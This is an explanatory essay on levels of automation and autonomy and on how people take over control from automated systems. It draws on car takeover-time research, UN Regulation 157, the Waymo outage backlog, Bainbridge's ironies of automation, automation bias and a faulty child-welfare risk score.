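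The separation of actions from goals is therefore the better reading, as long as it includes goals that people fixed in advance. But it leaves out whether anyone retains the right to change those goals, which matters for safety. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agency, makes this the criterion for autonomy. An agent is autonomous when no principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, retains authority over its behaviour. It doesn't matter whether the agent generated its goals itself or has had them since it was made. Nor does it matter how well the agent operates alone, since an agent under a principal's authority can do that too.

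The two definitions can give opposite results. A pump that can rewrite its target is autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition, but not under this theory as long as the hospital has the right to withdraw its mandate. The lost space probe isn't autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition, but it might be under this theory if its space agency has formally given it up. Authority is also different from controllability, because the hospital may have the right to withdraw the pump's mandate but no switch to do so.

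### Other uses of "autonomous"

ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy requires more than most people mean when they call a machine autonomous. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian institute for research on digitalisation, objects that under this definition the system also chooses which goal it pursues, and asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. The entry notes that the German engineering academy acatech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both assume that the goals come from outside. So do the definitions collected in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), in which a fully autonomous unmanned system accomplishes its assigned mission within a defined scope, which is full automation in ISO/IEC's terms.

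Legislators have not followed ISO/IEC either. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote in 2019 that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and the European Union adopted the phrase in its AI Act. The corresponding note in ISO/IEC 22989 uses "varying levels of automation". ISO itself uses the two terms inconsistently. The final draft of its standard for civil drones, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, has "automation" in the title, but its six levels run from "no autonomy" to "full autonomy".

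A hospital therefore can't infer from the words "fully autonomous" in a brochure that the pump is allowed to set its own target or that nobody can stop it.

### Scales that measure something else

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised the classic ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion only if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards, it acts by itself. It informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, and it ignores the person at level 10.

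For the pump, level 6 might mean a 30-second countdown before each dose increase. Besides dividing the work differently, the upper levels remove what TS 8200 requires for controllability. At level 9, the nurse can no longer count on learning the pump's state, and at level 10 her instructions have no effect. A pump that is fully automated in ISO/IEC's sense could be at level 7, with a complete display and a working stop button, or at level 10.

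*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An ordinary hospital syringe pump automates the last stage by moving the syringe with a motor, but leaves the decision to the nurse. A bedside monitor that measures blood pressure and predicts a drop automates only the first two. Even with three degrees of automation per stage, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, which a single ranking from low to high cannot express.

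The best-known scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International revised with ISO. It sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that the upper levels depend on what a driver has to do and where the system works. At level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver supervises it and does the rest. At level 3, the system does all the driving within a limited domain, such as a motorway in good weather, and the driver must respond to its requests to intervene. At level 4, nobody has to respond, and level 5 also removes the limits on the domain.

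Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes where the car can drive, but not what its occupants must do. Some summaries miss this distinction. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes level 4 as driving without supervision "under all conditions", but *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, restricts it to limited service areas.

*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* also links the levels to responsibility. Drivers are fully responsible at levels 1 and 2, might share responsibility at level 3, and have none at levels 4 and 5. Responsibility depends on whether a person has a duty to be ready to intervene, rather than on whether they can. For example, a passenger in a level 4 car may have a stop button within reach but is not responsible for failing to press it.

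More recent work on AI agents often starts from the role of the person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. For example, a developer could make a very capable agent wait for approval before every payment. This separation is useful for control because a better model doesn't have to come with fewer opportunities to intervene.

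*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which covers systems that combine people, software and machinery, defines each level by the set of actions that the automation may control. It then uses reactive synthesis, which derives a controller from a formal description of the task, to check whether a given set is enough to meet the objectives safely, given how the person is expected to behave. This definition is precise, but it doesn't always rank the levels. For example, if one pump may only lower the dose and another may only raise it, neither set of actions contains the other, so neither pump has a higher level of automation.

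*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without necessary human supervision or correction. But its six levels depend on whether the system is deterministic, transparent, adaptable, cooperative and self-modifying, properties that bear on how predictable a system is, not on who controls it. These five yes-or-no properties allow 32 combinations, of which the scale names six. It has no level for a system that is both opaque and random, which fairly describes a language model that picks its words by chance.

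### A high level with a stop button, a low level without one

A passenger lift is fully automated, but it is still highly controllable for the people its designers intended to have control. It travels, stops at the right height and opens its doors without an operator. Passengers choose only the destination, and in many modern lifts they have an alarm but no stop button. A technician, however, can stop the lift with a switch on the cabin roof, and firefighters can often take it over with a key.

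An assistant at the bottom of the scale can be less controllable than a more automated system. Suppose the hospital's electronic record contains a calculator that displays a recommended dose, and the nurse can't correct it, switch it off or see which body weight it used. The calculator meets neither condition of TS 8200, but this does little harm as long as she can ignore the number and still control the treatment. If the hospital later connects the unchanged calculator to the pump, the lack of an off switch becomes dangerous.

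Some automated systems have to act too quickly for a person to control them. bidt lists airbags among the devices that have long acted without human control. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, so the driver can't stop it. Engineers accept this because an airbag has one simple function and a narrow trigger, which they can test thoroughly. Automatic emergency brakes also act faster than the driver, but SAE doesn't classify such momentary interventions as sustained driving automation, so a car that has them can still be at level 0.

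The level of automation and the degree of outside control are not completely independent. Conditional automation requires an external agent who is ready to take over, so the system must let the agent do so. A conditionally automated pump, for example, needs a manual mode. High and full automation do not require such an agent, so designers have to decide separately how much control to provide. ISO/IEC accordingly call controllability important at every level of automation, and TS 8200 has a separate clause on controllability levels.

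Several scales add control as automation increases. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the vehicle levels to company software. At level 2, the system only recommends actions from a fixed catalogue. At level 3, it executes actions of low or moderate criticality and passes on anything outside its domain. At level 4, it also executes highly critical actions, but it must follow a reversibility rule, and its fallback is to return to an earlier stable state. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), level 4 is "full automation". The system plans and carries out the mission, but humans still monitor its decisions and actions on a regular schedule.

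*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, combines automation and outside control in a single scale. It assigns an automated lending decision to its highest level, "human-out-of-the-loop", if people can't override the decision afterwards. Adding an appeals desk would therefore lower the system's level without any change to its code. According to the catalogue, people at the highest level can only decide whether to use the application and perhaps set it up. One of its examples is the robot vacuum cleaner, but most owners can also press its button or pick it up while it is cleaning. A single scale is convenient for an auditor who wants one category, but it can't represent the common case of a machine that runs without help and still lets people intervene.

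### Objections to level scales

A single automation level for a whole machine doesn't show how its functions differ. TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a*, a British scale for construction machinery, contrasts a compactor, which is relatively easy to automate because its role is narrowly defined, with an excavator, which is versatile and whose manufacturers will probably automate one function after another. Similarly, a hospital pump may automatically stop when a sensor finds air in the tube and hold its flow rate, but leave the dose to the nurse. Calling the pump "partially automated" is correct, but the nurse can't tell from that label which of the three tasks she has to do.

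Levels also depend on the situation. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites Huang and colleagues' view that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity". *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) likewise defines autonomy only with respect to a task, and attributes more of it to a system that can manage the task under more diverse conditions. The conditional pump may work alone for hours with a stable patient. If the patient starts to bleed internally, blood pressure falls and the pump gives more noradrenaline, although the patient needs blood and a surgeon. The pump is still at the same level of automation but is no longer competent for the situation, and it may not detect that it has left its domain.

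The numbers are not comparable across scales either. *Autonomy*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's classification for research software, puts a script that runs exactly as its operator expects at level 0. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* puts a script that a human triggers at level 1. "Full automation" is level 4 for spacecraft and level 5 for cars. Within one scale, the numbers rank the levels but don't show how far apart they are, so it makes no sense to average a pump's levels or to say that a level 4 car is twice as automated as a level 2 car.

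The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. One of its reasons was that they direct attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together.

That goes too far when people need a quick answer to a narrow question. NHTSA's summary for drivers reduces level 2 to "you drive, you monitor" and level 4 to "system drives, you ride", and a driver who remembers only this knows what she has to do. Scales work best for this when the level refers to one named function under stated conditions. For the pump, "conditional automation of the dose, for adults who are not bleeding" would be far more informative than "level 3".

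Even such a label describes the role that the designers intended people to play, which may differ from the one they actually play. A conditionally automated pump requires a nurse who is ready to take over. If she is looking after three other patients and needs two minutes to reach the bed, the pump runs for that time with nobody ready to correct it.

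## How is control handed over, and what does it cost?

The nurse who needs two minutes to reach the bed does not control the pump during that time, even though she has the authority to take over and a manual mode that works. ISO/IEC call the change from one controller to another a *transfer of control*. One controller releases a set of control points (*disengagement*), and another takes them over (*engagement*). The transfer does not include what the new controller then does with them, so it is complete once the nurse has switched the pump to manual, even if she leaves the dose unchanged.

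Researchers have timed many handovers of control in cars. If the vehicle is the system under control, the driving software and the driver are its two controllers.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling on a motorway at 130 km/h while its driver reads a newspaper. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the software needs. A complete handover then has seven states.

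| State | What happens in the car | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The software steers and brakes while the driver reads. | The software doesn't detect that the markings end, so it issues no request. |
| Request | An alarm sounds and a message appears on the display. | The alarm comes too late, or the driver misses it or thinks it is false. |
| Release | The software gives up the steering and the brakes. | It lets go before the driver is ready, or gives up only one of the two. |
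| Engagement and confirmation | The driver takes the wheel and the software registers this. | The software registers a knee against the wheel as a takeover. |
| Intervention | The driver brakes and follows the diversion. | She brakes too hard or swerves. |
| Safe state | The car passes the roadworks slowly under her control. | The car stops, but in a lane with fast traffic behind it. |
| Return | She switches the automation back on. | She presses the button, the automation doesn't start, and she picks up her newspaper. |

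The software can stop steering before or after the driver takes hold of the wheel, and each order is dangerous in a different way. If the software stops first, nobody steers until the driver takes hold, and the car travels 36 metres every second in the meantime. If the driver takes hold first, both steer for a while, and she may steer left while the software steers right to stay in the old lane.

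The driver and the software may also have conflicting information about who is in control. If she leans on the wheel while turning a page, the software may register a takeover and stop steering. She assumes the car is still steering itself, so nobody is steering. Conversely, if she turns the wheel to avoid a cone, but too gently for the software to register it, she thinks she has taken over while the software steers back towards the cone.

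ISO/IEC note that engagement can include a confirmation of the transfer, which would catch some of these errors. They also distinguish between a *sufficient* condition, which causes a change of state by itself, and a *necessary* one, without which the change cannot happen. A hand on the wheel makes sense as a necessary condition for releasing the steering, but as a sufficient condition it is weak confirmation because it doesn't show that the driver is looking at the road.

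If the new controller is far away, the confirmation can get lost. Suppose a car offers control to a remote operator, who accepts, but the acceptance never arrives. The car's software cannot distinguish this from a refusal. An acknowledgement of the acceptance could get lost too, and so could an acknowledgement of that. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. Designers can still choose which error a lost message causes. If the car keeps driving until it receives the acceptance, a lost message results in two controllers instead of none, and a priority rule can resolve the conflict. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping in cars, contains such a rule. The driver can override the system at any time, and her input has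 priority even while the system is active.

TS 8200 also defines the *atomic operation*, which a system performs either completely or not at all. An atomic handover would prevent the driver from getting control of the steering while the software still controlled the brakes. But it could transfer only the control points, and the driver may need several more seconds to start paying attention.

Resetting and trying again after a failed handover works well for a pump that can safely hold its last dose for another minute. When the car resets, it returns to automated driving and keeps moving towards a place where the automation will no longer work, so each new attempt leaves less distance for the next one.

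### What an intervention costs

ISO/IEC define the *cost of control* as the resources used to exercise control, plus the external effects. The resources include time, space, energy, material and anything else consumable. The external effects include side effects such as a change in the environment. ISO/IEC treat the cost of transferring control separately, and this cost arises even if the new controller changes nothing.

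A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 108 metres during a three-second transfer of control. If the driver then brakes, this wears the brakes, uses extra fuel to accelerate again and lengthens the journey. It also affects other people, because the cars behind have to brake too and one of them may be following too closely.

The definition covers the cost of performing control but not the cost of being ready to perform it. A hospital must pay a nurse to be on call even on nights when the pump never alerts her. For a system that rarely needs help, standby may cost far more than all the interventions together, so an operator who counts only the cost of control will underestimate the total.

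Some side effects are permanent, like the cut in the steel sheet, because a reset restores only the system. If a false alarm leads a nurse to stop the noradrenaline pump for half an hour, restarting it does not revive tissue that has died by then. An operator should therefore consider what an intervention will do to the surroundings before considering whether the system can recover.

A simple comparison shows when an intervention is worth its cost. Let p be the probability of harm if nobody intervenes, H the loss that the intervention would prevent, and C its cost. On average, intervening pays off when

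p × H > C

If an emergency stop on a plastics line ruins €2,000 of material and would prevent €50,000 of damage, it is worthwhile once the probability of damage exceeds 4%. If plastic also hardens inside the machine and the repair costs another €20,000, the threshold rises to 44%. The operator would then benefit from a gentler intervention, such as finishing the current part and emptying the machine before switching it off, if there is enough time. If people could be hurt, she would intervene at a much lower probability.

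### The time condition

An intervention prevents harm only if all its steps fit into the time that remains:

detection + alert + takeover + corrective action < time until harm

Suppose the car in the example will hit a barrier in 8 seconds. The software needs 1 second to detect the barrier, then immediately sounds the alarm. The driver needs 3 seconds to take over and 3 seconds to steer around the barrier. The total is 7 seconds, which leaves 1 second to spare. If she needs 15 seconds to take over, the sequence lasts 19 seconds and misses the deadline by 11. She has at most 4 seconds to take over, because detection and steering use the other 4.

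At 130 km/h, a car travels 289 metres in 8 seconds. Designers can gain time by using sensors that detect the barrier from further away or by making the car slow down. At 60 km/h, the car takes about 17 seconds to cover the same distance, which is plenty for a driver who needs 3 seconds to take over but still about 2 seconds too few for one who needs 15. Software can also start braking while the alarm is sounding, so that the steps overlap and the driver has more time to take over.

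Takeover time is easy to underestimate. Researchers commonly measure it up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%, but a driver can do either before understanding the surrounding traffic. The time needed to understand it has to be counted as part of the corrective action, or the estimate of total time will be too low.

Some cars on the road give the driver hardly any time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested real vehicles in situations where the automation reached its limits and the car left its lane. One vehicle requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have been too late, so in practice drivers had to notice the problem themselves.

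### How long drivers take

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied handovers without an emergency, such as those before a motorway exit, in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). They had 26 people drive with an automated system while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and prompted them to take control or give it back. The drivers were aged 20 to 52, and the simulated speed was 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

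The drivers were under no time pressure, so a response time of 25.7 seconds doesn't mean a driver was unable to respond faster. But the requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, and a driver who has just taken over several times expects the next one. Someone who has been reading for an hour may well need longer.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, covering 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The experimental tasks explain part of this range. In one experiment, participants had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds.

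Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Change in the conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
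| Alarm by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds shorter (few studies) |

They found no consistent effect of age. Their explanation is that takeover times largely reflect how soon drivers *want* to respond, and that older drivers may be more cautious. This also fits the effect of extra time, since a driver who isn't in a hurry can check the mirrors and adjust her seat first. A slow takeover is therefore not necessarily bad, and a very fast one may be a sign of danger. In several of the experiments, some drivers responded quickly by braking or steering violently.

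Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Drivers may react more slowly in a simulator because a simulated barrier can't hurt anyone, while practice and expecting an alarm make them react faster. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. Experiments commonly use 7 seconds, but according to some of the studies they reviewed, this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good takeover. In one study, older people preferred to have 45 seconds rather than 15.

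### Why the average is the wrong design figure

Individual takeover times are usually skewed to the right, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a minority taking much longer. A designer who plans for the average leaves this minority without enough time.

In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, an experiment on level 3 driving, takeovers took 3.98 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds, and the slowest took 16.30 seconds. An average takeover would just fit within the 4 seconds allowed in the barrier example, but about 41% would come too late if the times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for data with a long right tail. The car would then have to allow about 10 seconds for the takeover alone to accommodate 99% of takeovers, or about 14 seconds to accommodate 99.9%.

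Even these figures are probably too optimistic. Under the same curve, a takeover of 16.3 seconds or more should occur about once in 3,000 cases, but one occurred in an experiment with only about 300. In a large fleet whose drivers receive 100,000 takeover requests a day, a time limit long enough for 99% of the requests is still too short for the other 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues likewise write that collisions depend on the outliers in their results and may come from cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They add that their data are unsuitable for deciding what time limit is safe. The 2.72 seconds is an average of the studies' average takeover times, but *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* treats it as roughly the minimum that a driver needs. It is also too low as an average, because the studies left out participants who never reacted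 and so had no takeover time.

In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (the correlation was 0.82), so a designer who sees the average rise should expect the slowest drivers to become even slower. But to set a limit, the designer needs the slowest drivers' actual times.

Simply choosing a very long limit doesn't solve the problem. According to Liang and colleagues, takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when the limit is unnecessarily long, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. They propose a variable limit instead:

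time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from signals such as where the driver is looking and whether her hands are free. If she is holding a phone, it would ask her to take over earlier. Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from the recommendations in the literature and add it to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Because these calculations mostly use average takeover times, the total of 8.65 seconds would be far too short for the driver who took 16.3 seconds, unless the car predicted that she would be slow. No prediction can give an unconscious driver enough time to take over.

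### The transition demand and a fallback without a driver

United Nations Regulation No. 157 deals with this by not relying on the driver to respond. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane for extended periods, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties.

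The system hands over control by issuing a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over the driving task. The regulation distinguishes between planned events, such as the motorway exit on the route, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that falls from a lorry. When the system issues the demand, it must switch off any film or other distraction on the car's own displays. It must also operate the wipers, lights and demister as needed, so that the driver can see the road when she takes over. Investigators can later use a data recorder to determine how the driver and the system interacted, which helps if there is a dispute over which of them was driving.

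If the driver doesn't resume control during this *transition phase*, or if a severe failure occurs, the system has to carry out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. Possible stopping places include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane and, if necessary, the car's current lane.

Some dangers leave no time to involve the driver. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent the collision. At 130 km/h, braking at this rate takes about 130 metres, so a stationary obstacle closer than that meets the definition. At that speed the car would reach it within 3.6 seconds, less than the average takeover time in the level 3 experiment, and the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre itself.

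With such a fallback, the time condition no longer includes the takeover. In the barrier example, detection and corrective action together take 4 seconds, which leaves 4 seconds. But a system that first waits for the driver needs enough time for both the wait and the manoeuvre. If it waits 10 seconds at 130 km/h and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it covers about 520 metres before stopping. It can plan for this at a motorway exit, because the exit is on the map. If a load falls from the lorry in front, the system has to start slowing down long before the 10 seconds are over.

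A car without a driver has no one to receive a transition demand. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would therefore exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if authorities have already approved them under the separate UN regulation for automated driving systems.

A fallback also has drawbacks. A car that stops in its own lane protects its passengers from the roadworks ahead but exposes them to the traffic behind. Whether it has reached a safe state depends on the place as much as on the car. Fallbacks vary in quality, and a specification can grade them. The side effects multiply if many cars stop at the same time.

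### When a whole fleet sends requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request a *confirmation check* before proceeding. This is a limited form of control because the car keeps driving itself and the check governs a single decision.

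The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. Because so many lights had failed together, the requests came in a burst and a backlog built up. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which Waymo concedes added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo mainly attributes the gridlock to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

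Waymo doesn't publish the number of requests or the waiting times, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 1,000 cars together send 10 requests a minute on a normal day, and 20 employees need 30 seconds for each. The employees can answer 40 a minute, four times as many as they receive. During a power cut, requests rise to 100 a minute while the employees work at the same speed. The backlog then grows by 60 requests a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits 15 minutes for an answer.

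The staffing in this example is generous as long as the cars need help at different times. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update makes them need help at the same time, so the average number of requests is a poor basis for staffing, just as the average takeover time is a poor basis for a time limit. The time condition should also include the waiting time. A car at a traffic light that has lost power needs help before it starts to block other traffic, and 15 minutes is far too late.

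Stopped cars can create further requests for remote assistance. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to move a particular car first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Answering requests in order of arrival may not free any cars, because the car that sent the first request may be stuck behind one that sent a later request.

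Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and directed the whole fleet to pull over and park. This command transferred the cars to a safe state without requiring hundreds of individual answers. Waymo then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, which also avoids another burst of requests.

As a remedy, Waymo is giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in the early days of the service and that they worked in smaller outages. Fewer requests will make a backlog less likely, but each check was also a chance to stop a car from making a mistake. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often the checks led to a different decision, and Waymo gives no figure for this. If people nearly always told the car to go ahead, the checks mostly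 caused delay, but if they often held a car back, Waymo will have to find another way to catch those errors.

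## Do people intervene well when they have the means?

A remote operator who approves nearly every request from a robotaxi may be right each time, or she may have stopped looking at the camera images, and her approval rate doesn't show which. To judge how well people supervise a machine, researchers need to know when the machine was wrong and what the supervisor did at that moment.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people might intervene badly. She was a psychologist writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. In a mostly automated plant, the operator has to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong.

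Taking over in an emergency demands more skill than ordinary operation, but automation gives the operator less practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching, he may overshoot and overcorrect like a beginner. He then can't easily tell whether the readings are swinging because of the original fault or his own corrections.

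The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they take over. An operator who has to react quickly to an alarm must decide with very little information.

Even monitoring an automated system is difficult. Laboratory studies had found that highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still if the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than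 the operator.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on a simulator. The systems that fail least often may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators learn the least on the job. She argued from earlier studies and did not measure the size of these effects in a working plant.

### Missed errors and needless overrides

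A supervisor can make two opposite mistakes. She can accept a wrong output, or she can override a correct one.

Psychologists use two terms for the habits behind the first mistake. *Complacency* means monitoring a system too little because it has usually worked. *Automation bias* means following a system even though available information would show that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide automation bias into two errors. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a bank clerk misses a forged payslip that the software has passed. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the clerk refuses a sound application because the software has marked it red.

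The second mistake often results from *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to ignore a system once they have seen it make errors. Letting users adjust an algorithm's output makes them less averse to it. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, while people who must answer for their decisions over-rely less.

A supervisor improves a system's results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a lender's system gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. A clerk reviews them all and corrects half of the 50 wrong ones, which removes 25 errors. If she also reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 errors, and the lender ends up with 63 wrong decisions instead of 50. In this example, she helps only if she reverses fewer than about 2.6% of the correct decisions.

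If the system improves to 990 correct decisions and she still catches half of the errors, this limit falls to 0.5%. The supervisor therefore has to be more selective as the system improves. This calculation gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one often does more harm than the other. A clerk who delays ten good loans to stop one that would ruin a family may well do more good than harm.

### Does more automation make recovery harder?

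Human-factors researchers call one version of Bainbridge's argument the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which tested this prediction.

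The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each study by degree of automation and compared this ranking with a ranking of people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

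The contrast was greater in six studies that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. In intensive care, a monitor that predicts a fall in blood pressure is the first kind of system, and a pump that chooses the dose is the second. A nurse who still chooses the dose herself keeps thinking about the patient and may find it easier to carry on when the software fails. But six studies are few, and not all of them included a breakdown. Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect, and most of the 18 studies used students as participants.

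Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator while a computer automated them to different degrees. The crews did not handle failures worse when they had more automation, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) even increased.

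Wickens and colleagues reply that the lumberjack effect concerns an assistant that breaks down or recommends a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer guiding the crews kept working, and they find it unsurprising that a working assistant didn't make fault management worse. They also object that the awareness test covered which plant parameters mattered but not their current values, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

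The objection about the valve is the strongest, because it means the experiment provides no evidence about the case that matters most for control. The critics concede, however, that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, results from student experiments may not apply to complex systems at all. Research on driving has not settled the matter either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload in some earlier studies, while in others the workload was similar to that of manual driving.

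### Hotline staff and a faulty risk score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff handle wrong outputs in their daily work. Call workers on the county's hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide which reports should lead to an investigation, and since August 2016 a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

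The fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, such as zeros wrongly returned by database queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more cases with high scores and fewer with low ones. They did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, even though dropping a labelled case required a supervisor's approval.

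Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

"Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the tool would have calculated from correct inputs. A family with a correct score of 16 may still have needed a visit, so the 57% is not an error rate. Some evidence suggests that the staff chose well. When social workers investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. But the decision to open a case is another official's judgement, and it doesn't show what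 later happened to the children.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they suggest two reasons. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to assess such cases before the tool existed. Staff who started later might not do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants that rely on the skills of their former manual operators.

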